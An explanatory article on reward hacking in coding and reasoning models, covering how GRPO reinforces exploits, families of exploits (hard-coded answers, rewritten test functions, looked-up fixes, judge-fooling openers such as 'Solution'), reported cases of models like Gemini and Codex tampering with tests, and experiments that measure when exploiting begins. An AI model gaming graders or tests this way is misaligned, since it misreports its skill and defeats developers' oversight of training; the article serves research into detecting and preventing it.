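# Telling whether a trained model learned the intended skill or an exploit of its scoring, and how long the diagnosis takes

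## How scored training works and what counts as an exploit

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning model earns a high score in training without doing the task that the score was supposed to measure. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries a task, a grader scores the try, and a training program adjusts the model's internal settings to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, rely on this method for mathematics and programming because a program can check the answers without a human. But a rising score may mean either that the model has got better at the task or that it has found a flaw in the checking.

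OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for finishing the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing well enough. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. On average, it scored 20 percent more than human players. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues attribute the result to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for progress towards a goal to make learning easier. Here, the rewards for hitting targets changed which behaviour earned the most points.

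The points in the game are the proxy reward, the score that the grader gives. The intended reward is the score that a perfect judge of the designer's aim would give, and for the burning boat it would have been close to zero. Anyone who watched a few seconds of video could see the gap, but it is much harder to see when the agent is a language model editing software.

### One bug, eight attempts

Django, a toolkit for building websites in Python, had a bug that let through usernames ending in an invisible line break. The small repair changes the symbol that marks the end of the text in a matching pattern. This bug is one of 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how these problems work. The model receives the original bug report and the code from before the repair, but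 it does not see the tests, all of which it must pass. Some tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Others pass both before and after the repair, and check that the model hasn't broken something else.

Training environments look much the same, and their builders mostly take them from public projects in the same way (Gui, 2026, *Coding or Cheating?*). The environment is the simulated setting in which the model acts. Here it consists of an old copy of Django, tools for reading and editing files, a command line, and rules about what the model may touch. The task is the bug report together with its grader, which is the test suite. An attempt is one complete try, from reading the report to handing in the changed code, after which the grader returns 1 or 0. Papers also call an attempt a "rollout", "trajectory" or "episode".

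A single score means little without something to compare it with. *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced a simple comparison called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives each attempt an "advantage":

advantage = (score of this attempt − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

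Suppose the model tries the Django bug eight times and one attempt passes. The mean score is 1/8, or 0.125. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* gives a shortcut for the standard deviation of right-or-wrong scores, which is √(k(G−k))/G for k passes among G attempts. Here that is √7/8, or about 0.33. The passing attempt's advantage is 0.875/0.33, about +2.65, and each of the seven failed attempts gets about −0.38. The update then makes the passing attempt's text more probable and the failed attempts' text less probable.

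Those numbers are the same whether the winning attempt fixed the username check or passed the tests with a trick. Training reinforces the trick just as it would reinforce a real solution, as Gui puts it, because the score doesn't reflect the difference. The full GRPO formula also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy, but neither term depends on how an attempt got its score. The advantage applies to every token (word or word fragment) of the attempt. If the model spent a hundred steps of the winning attempt reading the code carefully and then deleted the failing test, the reading and the deletion both get +2.65.

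On hard tasks, this arithmetic can strongly reinforce exploits. When all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. When four pass, each success gets only +1. A lone success gets the largest push, and if the task is beyond the model's ability, that success is quite likely to be an exploit. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write programs for graphics chips, describes early experiments in which smaller models could not write working programs and instead copied the reference implementation that came with the task. These copies were probably the only attempts to earn any reward. Switching to a more capable starting model reduced the exploiting but did not eliminate it.

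*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that each training step for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or 512 attempts per update. The run lasted 10,400 steps and about 198 hours, which comes to some 5.3 million attempts, or roughly 27,000 an hour. No team reads them all, but a team can save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular steps, and go back to one if something went wrong. DeepSeek also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. With that setting, an exploit that lasts long enough becomes part of the reference, and the penalty for drift no longer pulls the model away from it.

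### Four common exploits

A loophole is a flaw in an environment or grader that lets a model score well without doing the task. Most loopholes that matter for coding models fall into a few types.

Hard-coding answers is the crudest exploit. On the Django bug, the model would write code that rejects exactly the usernames in the tests and leaves the faulty pattern alone. To do this, it must see the tests or guess them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) deliberately made this easy by putting most of the test cases for 154 hard programming problems in the folder where the agent worked. On the 145 problems with clear instructions, 0.7 percent of attempts by OpenAI's Codex and 2.1 percent of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Code contained hard-coded answers.

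A model can also alter the tests. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) studied a model that could overwrite the function running its tests during training. Some of the model's replacement functions printed the test values without comparing them to anything. Others checked only the simple examples from the problem statement.

Looked-up solutions are harder to classify, because looking things up is ordinary engineering. They become a problem when the bug is old and its fix is public, as Django's is. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes an agent working on a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing program. The agent could not reproduce the bug because the machine had a version of jq built after the fix. It inferred that someone had already solved the problem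 and searched for that solution instead of working one out.

The last family is text that a judging model wrongly accepts. Many tasks have no test suite, so a second language model compares the answer with a reference and outputs yes or no. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this weakness when one of their training runs collapsed. The model's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opener such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept rewarding them. When they tested that judge separately on general-knowledge questions, it accepted the bare word "Solution" 69 percent of the time. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) lists newer candidates for this exploit, including "Final Decision: Yes" repeated five times.

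For this reason, DeepSeek used rule-based checks instead of learned judges in its reasoning training. It did use a learned reward model for general helpfulness, and *DeepSeek-R1* shows one run with such a model in which the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. This can happen without any single answer looking like tampering. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, accommodates such cases by sorting exploits by what they act on, from surface features of the text to the environment itself.

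### What is not an exploit

Most bad attempts are ordinary failures rather than exploits. On the clear problems in *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues classed 21 to 37 percent of attempts, depending on the agent, as legitimate but incorrect. "Heuristic" solutions fall between these failures and outright cheating. An example is code that handles small inputs properly but returns 0 for every large one because 0 is usually right. Gabor and colleagues consider such solutions undesirable but don't count them as reward hacking. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) also excludes solutions of uncertain generality if nothing suggests that the model built them around the tests. Heuristic solutions made up 20.7 percent of Claude Code's attempts in *EvilGenie*, so counting them as exploits would have raised its exploit rate from about 2 percent to nearly 23.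 Comparing exploit rates between papers therefore requires checking how each paper defines an exploit.

A model can also exploit the scoring and solve the task in the same attempt. In one *EvilGenie* case, Google's Gemini changed the testing script, then submitted a solution that was correct by the original script. Gabor and colleagues counted this as reward hacking, and *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* also judges the act rather than the outcome. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* avoids the choice by using five labels: correct, incorrect, successful exploit, failed exploit, and correct with an attempted exploit. The finer labels seem useful because a correct answer is evidence that the model has the skill even if it also tampered with the test, but the training update will still reinforce the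 tampering along with the solution.

A model can also score well by remembering a repair. When OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only the identification number of the Django username task, the model recited the repair, including the new pattern and the line numbers. Gui counts such recall as honest work because the knowledge was in the model before the attempt began. That is a fair way to define cheating, but the score is still weak evidence that the model can fix bugs it has not seen. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified partly for this reason. A held-out test, which the model could neither see nor be rewarded on during training, does not necessarily distinguish recall from skill. The recited repair is correct, so it would pass extra tests of the username bug, and testing the skill would require a new bug.

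Other tasks have faulty instructions. In one SWE-bench Verified problem, about the Python code checker pylint, the tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the bug report. A correct repair that uses any other name scores 0. A model can pass only by guessing the name, remembering it or using an exploit, and training on such a task would reward all three. In *EvilGenie*, Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine ambiguous problems, compared with one of the 145 clear ones. Gabor and colleagues point out that some of the nine were essentially impossible to pass without hard-coding.

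Tests can be too weak as well as too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* lists, as one category of broken task, those whose tests barely check the requested feature, so an incomplete fix passes. A model might make an honest effort at such a task, stop halfway and still score 1, with nothing suspicious in the record. This is still reward hacking under the usual definition, high reward without completing the intended task, whether or not the model meant to exploit the tests. Krakovna and colleagues concede that brilliant solutions and loopholes lie on one spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart, so someone has to specify what the task was for.

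### Onset, notice, diagnosis, repair

The time it takes to find an exploit depends on when measurement starts and stops. Onset is the training step at which exploits reach a stated share of attempts. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines it as the first step at which at least half of the sampled attempts exploit the scoring. This threshold is late enough that the updates may already have been strengthening the exploit for some time, and an alert team could notice it before onset. A study that set the threshold at a tenth would report an earlier onset for the same run, so onset figures should be reported with their threshold.

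Notice is the point at which someone sees that something is wrong, whether or not they understand the cause, and the detection delay is the time from onset to notice. At Poolside, a company that trains coding models, staff came in on a Monday and found that a training run's score on a programming benchmark had jumped 20 percent over the weekend. Adams, Patankar and Martin recall in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the jump immediately made them suspicious.

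Diagnosis also requires establishing which loophole the model used, in which environments, and how much of the gain it explains. Poolside's team quickly found one cause, a project history left in the environment from which the agent could recover the reference solution. Repair means closing the loophole and deciding what to do with the model that has already learned from it, such as going back to a checkpoint from before the exploit began. Poolside's first repair was not enough. The team found more exploits when it read further attempts, and had to start diagnosing again. If an outside company built the environment, that company may learn of the flaw even later.

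Experiments usually measure these intervals in training steps, while laboratories tend to report them in days. The number of steps in a day varies a great deal with the model and the length of the attempts. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run averaged about 52 steps an hour, which would come to some 3,000 steps between Friday evening and Monday morning.

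## Theory: why the score cannot separate skill from exploit

A pass rate adds together two quantities that a developer would want to know separately. Let s be the share of attempts that solve the task and e the share that pass through a loophole. The grader gives only the sum:

pass rate = s + e

A pass rate of 60 percent fits a model that solves 60 percent of its tasks and exploits none. It fits a model that solves none and exploits 60 percent just as well. More attempts make the figure more precise without narrowing this range. (An attempt that both tampers with the tests and solves the task counts here as solved, because the aim is to measure skill.)

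### What a second check adds

A second check can separate the two shares even if it makes mistakes, as long as someone knows how often it makes them. As an illustration, suppose a held-out test catches 80 percent of exploits, wrongly fails 5 percent of true solutions, and passes 45 percent of all attempts. Suppose also that any attempt the grader failed would fail this test too. Then:

s + e = 0.60

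0.95s + 0.20e = 0.45

If every pass were a true solution, 57 percent of attempts would pass the held-out test (0.95 × 0.60). The observed rate is 12 points lower. Each point that moves from s to e lowers the expected rate by 0.75 points, so e is 12/0.75, or 16 percent, and s is 44 percent. Roughly a quarter of the passes (16 of every 60) are exploits.

Subtracting 45 from 60 gives 15, which is nearly right only because two errors in the held-out test happen to almost cancel. The test misses exploits worth 3.2 points and wrongly fails solutions worth 2.2 points.

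The method comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade answers:

true share correct = (share judged correct + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer and q₀ the chance that it rejects a wrong one. In the example, 45 of the 60 attempts that passed the grader, or 0.75, also passed the held-out test. The formula gives (0.75 + 0.80 − 1)/0.75, or about 0.73, which is again 44 of the 60 attempts. The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, in which case the second equation adds no information.

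Someone still has to measure q₀ and q₁ by labelling a sample of attempts by hand. In one case that Lee and colleagues work through, where q₀ is 0.7 and q₁ is 0.9, about 200 labelled examples narrow the uncertainty to a range of 10 percentage points. Labelling that many is a modest amount of work for a laboratory.

### When the assumed error rates are wrong

The answer depends heavily on those two rates. With the same pass rates of 60 and 45 percent, different assumptions give very different results:

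| Exploits caught | True solutions wrongly failed | Exploited share | Solved share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 16% | 44% |
| 50% | 5% | 27% | 33% |
| 25% | 5% | 60% | 0% |
| 80% | 15% | 9% | 51% |
| 80% | 25% | 0% | 60% |

So the same observations fit both a model that never exploits the scoring and one that always does. If a team guesses the error rates, its conclusion depends mostly on that guess.

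Second checks in real use make mistakes of this size. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on 250 short Python tasks, using the original tests, about three per task, to reward it. Of the rewarded attempts, 2,821 failed a larger set of about 105 tests per task, but an audit confirmed only 48 percent of these as wrong code. Counting every failure on the larger set as a false pass would have roughly doubled the true number.

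A judge's error rates also change from one model to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. The same judge had a J of 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. The effect of mistakes in the assumed rates grows in proportion to 1/J, so it is largest when the judge is poor. In Fiedler's case study, using one model's error rates for both produced a confident but wrong estimate of which model was better.

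This is a problem during training because a model at step 1,000 is in effect a different model from the one at step 100. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that one checker rejected 68 percent of wrong answers at first but only 17 percent once a stronger model was writing them. Using rates measured early in a run could therefore greatly underestimate the exploited share later on.

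The catch rate is the harder of the two to measure. A team can ask engineers to write true solutions to test, but it can only test for exploits it already knows about. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for customer-transaction agents, points out that when a check finds nothing, the reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels.

### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

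All this is a way of measuring the damage afterwards. A designer might prefer to choose a proxy that can never rise while the intended reward falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a proxy exists. They work with policies, which are rules that give each possible action a probability in each situation; a language model is one. A proxy and an intended reward are hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

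J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_intended(A) > J_intended(B)

where J_proxy and J_intended are the average total rewards that a policy earns (a different J from Youden's). If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and moving to a policy with a higher proxy reward can never lower the intended one.

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room is worth one point to the owner, but the proxy gives points only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must pick a fixed set of rooms, this proxy is unhackable, because no set scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. If the robot can also act at random, the proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning only the attic, and only on half of all days, scores 0.5 on both, so the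 proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Their main theorem shows that this is general. Across all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the intended reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. Randomly mixing two policies can produce a policy with any value between theirs. If two rewards disagree about how a policy compares with these mixtures, they order some pair of policies differently. The result still holds when considering only policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

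For a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the intended reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds one exception, which is when the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) all lie on one line. The theorem is of limited use to someone writing a test suite, because it doesn't show that their tests are such a proxy, and nobody knows in advance which policies a training run will pass through. Skalse and colleagues don't settle the question for the remaining infinite sets, but they give one example where an unhackable proxy exists and one where it doesn't. The 2026 paper also finds that flaws in a simulated environment are worse than flaws in a reward, because there is no similar guarantee for them even when the set of policies is finite.

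A proxy is hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the intended reward, but training may never find that change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and call their definition arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also calls it too restrictive and proposes a definition based on how well the proxy correlates with the intended reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that hackability alone doesn't determine whether the resulting policy is beneficial or harmful. Still, the theorem implies that the grader's design alone can't justify treating a rising score as proof of progress.

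### The rise and fall of the intended reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic experiment on what happens when training optimizes a flawed proxy. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in bulk, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human raters and supplied the intended, or "gold", reward. Smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to imitate its preferences and served as proxies. Gao and colleagues then trained GPT-3 models to maximize the proxy score and tracked both scores. During training, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

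They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which is how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. With d as its square root, the gold reward in reinforcement learning followed

gold reward = d(α − β log d)

where α reflects the early gain and β the damage from pushing too far. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The whole gain is gone by the time d is e times as large, or about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller β and could take more optimisation. For best-of-n sampling, where the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the formula was d(α − βd). Gao and colleagues fitted it on up to 1,000 answers and then correctly predicted the result for 60,000.

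A team that knew α and β could stop training when the gold score peaks, but estimating them requires gold scores, which real training usually lacks. In these experiments, a penalty on KL divergence worked like stopping early and gave no better gold reward for the same distance from the starting model.

These curves are now mainly of historical interest. They come from learned reward models and GPT-3, and Gao and colleagues warned that the formulas might fail once models could manipulate the proxy. Later experiments with newer graders have found the same rise and fall, but also other shapes.

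*Rubric Dropout* (2026) is a close match. It trained a model on medical questions using a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a judging model checks. The gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy rose to 72 percent. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which used legal questions, found no visible rise in accuracy. The model got 42 of 84 held-out questions right at step 15, 37 at step 30 and 28 at step 45, while its proxy reward rose. That test is small, but on a larger set of 320 questions, the finished model got 141 wrong that it had originally got right, and four right that it had originally got wrong.

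In Zhang's experiment, by contrast, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on held-out tasks the model finished only 0.20 points behind one trained on the stronger tests. The share of passing programs that were wrong stayed about the same from the first steps onward, and the untrained model already wrote such programs. Training seems to have rewarded mistakes the model already made without teaching it to make more. The model was small and trained for only 400 steps, so the result may not hold for larger models or longer runs.

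How much a grader's mistakes harm training depends largely on whether the model can learn to trigger them. Random errors mostly slow learning. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that, with random errors, the model improves when Youden's J is above 0 and gets worse when it is below. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that reached 72 percent on a mathematics test even though the rewards for 40 percent of questions were wrong, compared with 76 percent when all rewards were correct. Errors that a model can trigger at will are much more dangerous. In another experiment from their survey, wrongly rewarding the keyword "python" cut accuracy from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

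Recent work also gives better guidance on how hard to optimize against a learned proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons behind the proxy and K is the allowed KL divergence. Because of the logarithm, ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more units of divergence. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that how well the proxy ranks the very best answers matters, rather than its average accuracy. This makes sense because training moves the model towards those answers.

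None of these shapes is visible in the training score. It rises when the intended reward rises, when it stalls and when it collapses.

### A correct grader and the wrong lesson

A model can also learn the wrong thing when the grader scores everything correctly. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this goal misgeneralisation. In a new environment, the agent still acts competently but appears to pursue a different goal from the one rewarded in training.

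Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right. In training, going right and getting the coin were the same thing, so the proxy reward equalled the intended reward on every attempt. A second check on the training levels would therefore have correctly found an exploited share of zero.

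Only a changed environment could reveal the difference, and even then the result needs a baseline. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59 percent of levels with random placement, but the baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent because the coin was often in the way. The 59 percent is therefore little evidence of even partial success. Fairly small changes to the training levels fixed the problem, though they required someone to think of moving the coin. Langosco and colleagues saw a great improvement when 2 percent of training levels had randomly placed coins, and in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) it was enough to vary the coin's position within the last fifth of the level.

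Medical imaging offers an example with real data, although it involves ordinary classifiers and no reinforcement learning. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 percent of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent at the National Institutes of Health. The researchers scored classifiers by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with 0.5 as chance. Because pneumonia rates differed so much between hospitals, ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

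A network trained on images from two hospitals scored 0.931 on new patients from the same hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. A separate network could identify which of the two hospitals an image came from more than 99.9 percent of the time, helped by cues such as the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

The second network shows that the information was there, but not that the pneumonia classifier used it. Zech and colleagues provided better evidence by changing how common pneumonia was at each site while keeping the total constant. With equal rates, the classifier scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. The shortcut improved the test result but made the classifier worse elsewhere. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the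 gap is large.

The test patients in this study were all new to the network, but they came from the same hospitals as the training patients. A held-out test for a coding model has the same weakness if its tasks share the regularities of the training tasks, for instance if the bug is always in the file that the bug report mentions.

### Two sources of delay

Suppose now that an exploit exists and that someone would recognise it on sight. It can still take a while to notice, partly because nobody reads every attempt. If a share p of attempts use the exploit, the chance of missing it in n random attempts is (1 − p)^n. Bringing that down to 5 percent requires

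n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Someone has to read about 300 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of finding an exploit that occurs in 1 percent of them, and about 3,000 if it occurs in 0.1 percent. If they find no exploit in 100 attempts, they can rule out with 95 percent confidence only frequencies above about 3 percent.

This illustration assumes that attempts are independent, that the exploit's frequency is constant and that the reader never misses it. A reader who recognises the exploit half the time needs to read twice as many attempts. Reading several attempts at the same task also helps less than the formula suggests, because a loophole tends to affect all of them or none. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures within groups of eight attempts, though some of that may reflect the difficulty of the task. An automatic monitor can check every attempt, but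 people must then sort through its false alarms.

The other delay is the time the exploit takes to spread. If p is the share of attempts that use it, the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are −4.6 at 1 percent and 0 at 50 percent. If each training step raises the log-odds by 0.1, the exploit takes about 46 steps to go from 1 to 50 percent of attempts, and at step 23 it is still in only 9 percent. Before that, it takes about another 46 steps to go from one in 10,000 attempts to 1 percent, and someone reading the attempts during that time would be unlikely to see it.

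The constant 0.1 is a simplifying assumption, and measured onsets need not follow it. The equations of Rad and colleagues imply that if only the exploit earns reward, the increase in log-odds per step is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is five times larger at 50 percent than at 1 percent. The climb from 1 to 50 percent then takes about 20 steps if the increase is 0.1 at the start, or about 98 if it is 0.1 at the end. In the same equations, a behaviour that the model never tries cannot become more frequent, so the count of steps starts only when the model first happens to try the exploit.

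This example combines the two delays. Suppose the exploit starts in 1 percent of attempts and grows with a rate constant of 0.1 per step, and an engineer reads one random attempt from each step. The engineer has a 95 percent chance of having seen the exploit by about step 35, when a quarter of all attempts use it. At the pace of DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, about 52 steps an hour, reaching step 35 takes 40 minutes, and the exploit passes 50 percent about 13 minutes later. To have the same chance of finding the exploit while it is still at 1 percent, the engineer would have to read 300 attempts, which would take 25 hours at five minutes each.

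## Experiments with planted loopholes: when exploiting begins

The growth rate in that example was an assumption. To measure real growth rates, researchers plant a loophole in an environment, train a model there and score every attempt twice. One score is the proxy reward, which the model is trained on. The other comes from a clean grader, which stands in for the intended reward and doesn't affect training. When the proxy reward rises while the clean grader's score falls, the model is exploiting the loophole, and the researchers can see at which training step this began.

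Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, use a very simple design. The model gets a few numbers and must combine them by arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and the test is in another. The model can edit both files, so it can also change the target or disable the test. The clean grader redoes the arithmetic with the original numbers, which takes almost no compute and gives an unambiguous result.

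### SimHack's 325 runs

Deng and colleagues collected a much larger set of 325 runs using two small open models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B (0.6 and 4 billion parameters). The runs contain more than 19.3 million attempts and took about 9,000 hours on A100 graphics chips. The tasks are medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. An attempt earns 0.5 points if the code compiles and 3 more if it passes the full tests or exploits the loophole.

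In 305 of the runs, the model could supply its own version of the function that tests its code. In the other 20, code that handled only the examples printed in the task earned full reward. In those 20 runs, an attempt counted as an exploit only if it passed every printed example and failed every hidden test, which excludes most genuine solutions that have a bug. The study defines onset as the point when exploits reach half of the attempts. If a run never reaches that point, the study treats its last step as the onset.

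In these runs, a model that exploited more before training sometimes took much longer to reach onset than one that exploited less. This may be partly because some exploits spread better than others. Among programs that passed only the printed examples, ordinary wrong code was common at first and hard-coded answers were rare, but hard-coded answers eventually became the main type. Onset also varied between runs with the same starting model, task order, learning rate (the size of each update) and number of attempts per task.

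SimHack, the simulator that Deng and colleagues built to predict onset, ignores the model's parameters and tracks only its behaviour:

1. The researchers sample the untrained model on every task, 1,024 times each in the main environment, and record how often it solves the task, exploits the grader or does neither.
2. The simulator takes the next tasks in the recipe and draws an outcome for each attempt from those frequencies.
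3. It compares each outcome's reward with the rest of the group, as GRPO does.
4. It adjusts the odds of solving and of exploiting for every task, including tasks outside the current batch.
5. It moves on to the next batch, using the new odds, until the run ends.

For the adjustment, let Δ be how far training has moved the log-odds of a behaviour on a given task, relative to doing neither. Leaving out some smoothing between steps, the rule is

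new Δ = Δ + ρ(AΔ + b)

where ρ follows the learning rate, A strengthens or weakens the shifts already made, and b adds new ones. Both A and b depend on the outcomes just drawn. To learn how, Deng and colleagues took ten real runs of the 0.6B model and chose the values that made the recorded behaviour most probable. An outcome on one task can change A and b for all the others, so an exploit rewarded on one problem can make exploits more likely elsewhere.

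They then predicted onset for eight recipes with the 4B model and trained each recipe ten times. They repeatedly split the ten runs into two groups of five and used the median onset of one group as the target. The simulator's median was off by 11.3 percent on average, compared with 23.5 percent for the median of the other five runs.

The simulation predicts real runs better than other real runs do because a median of five real runs is noisy when repeats differ this much, while the simulator could average over 100 simulated runs. One recipe, with a lower learning rate, shows zero error for both methods, probably because none of its runs reached onset. Without that recipe, the simulation still does better, with an error of 12.9 percent against 26.9 percent for the real runs. Its advantage almost disappears, however, in predicting the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset, which a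 cautious team would care about more than the median.

The method takes fairly little compute. Its ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while five runs of the larger model would take about 245 GPU-hours for every recipe. But each new starting model also requires sampling 992 tasks 1,024 times each, which adds about a million attempts, about as many as 4,000 training steps produce.

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four task orders from a set of candidates and then trained with them. Onset came 96.6 percent later on average than with four standard orders, and the rate of clean solutions before onset was 4.7 percent higher in relative terms. One of the standard orders puts the most exploit-prone tasks first, and another goes from easy to hard, which led to earlier onset than many alternatives. The gain over a random order may therefore be smaller than 96.6 percent.

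### Rare exploits and hard tasks

Starting frequency does matter when everything else stays the same. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 1 billion parameters wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden bonus for using a particular word. Each run rewarded a different word:

| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half of stories had it |
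|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

The constant growth rate of 0.1 per step assumed earlier is about right for these figures. The log-odds of "midnight" rose by about 0.23 per step, those of "copper" by 0.13 and those of "Tuesday" by 0.06. Rare exploits grow more slowly, as the equations of Rad and colleagues predict. The percentages for the three rarest words match one, two and three appearances in 640 stories. If they come from such small counts, the true frequencies are quite uncertain.

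This is consistent with the SimHack result, because the forest runs compare single words under one recipe, whereas the starting rate in SimHack combines exploits on hundreds of tasks.

The difficulty of the honest task also affects when exploiting begins. In another set of runs, Prime Intellect gave a hidden bonus for using the word "silver" in short texts that also had to follow writing rules. The word appeared in half of the texts by step 38 when the model earned credit for the rules only if it satisfied all of them, which it almost never did. Reaching half took 47 steps when only the easiest rule counted, and 77 when seven rules earned partial credit. Prime Intellect's explanation is that when a task is hopeless or already mastered, the model can gain only from the hidden bonus. These seem to be single runs, so differences of a few steps mean little.

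The evidence is stronger for the part of that explanation about hopelessness. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, limited how many correct attempts per step could contribute to the update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, successful exploiting began earlier in both of their models. Wong, Engels and Nanda, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, varied task difficulty instead. Without a monitor, all of their runs on hard programming tasks ended up exploiting, compared with 60 percent of runs on easier tasks, where exploiting began about 70 steps later. Doubling the easier runs to 800 steps changed little, so the easier tasks seem to have prevented some of the exploiting rather than just delaying it.

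This fits the way GRPO reinforces a success most strongly when it is the only one in its group. This may also explain why training on easy tasks before hard ones did badly in SimHack, since the model may already have found the exploit by the time it reaches the hard tasks.

### Biased judging models

Planting a loophole is harder when the grader is itself a language model, because such judges have unknown biases of their own. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add a known one. In their environment, called CHERRL, one judge scores an answer against a rubric and a second judge looks only for a chosen feature:

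proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The features were particular words or phrases, a fixed layout, a warm closing line, and praise of the answer itself. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions.

CHERRL defines onset as the first step at which two quantities both pass their thresholds: the average gap between proxy and clean reward, and the share of top-scoring answers that contain the feature. Since any choice of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, CHERRL uses the most common result from 12 combinations, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15 to 30 percent. These shares are well below the 50 percent used in SimHack, so CHERRL would generally put onset earlier on the same curve.

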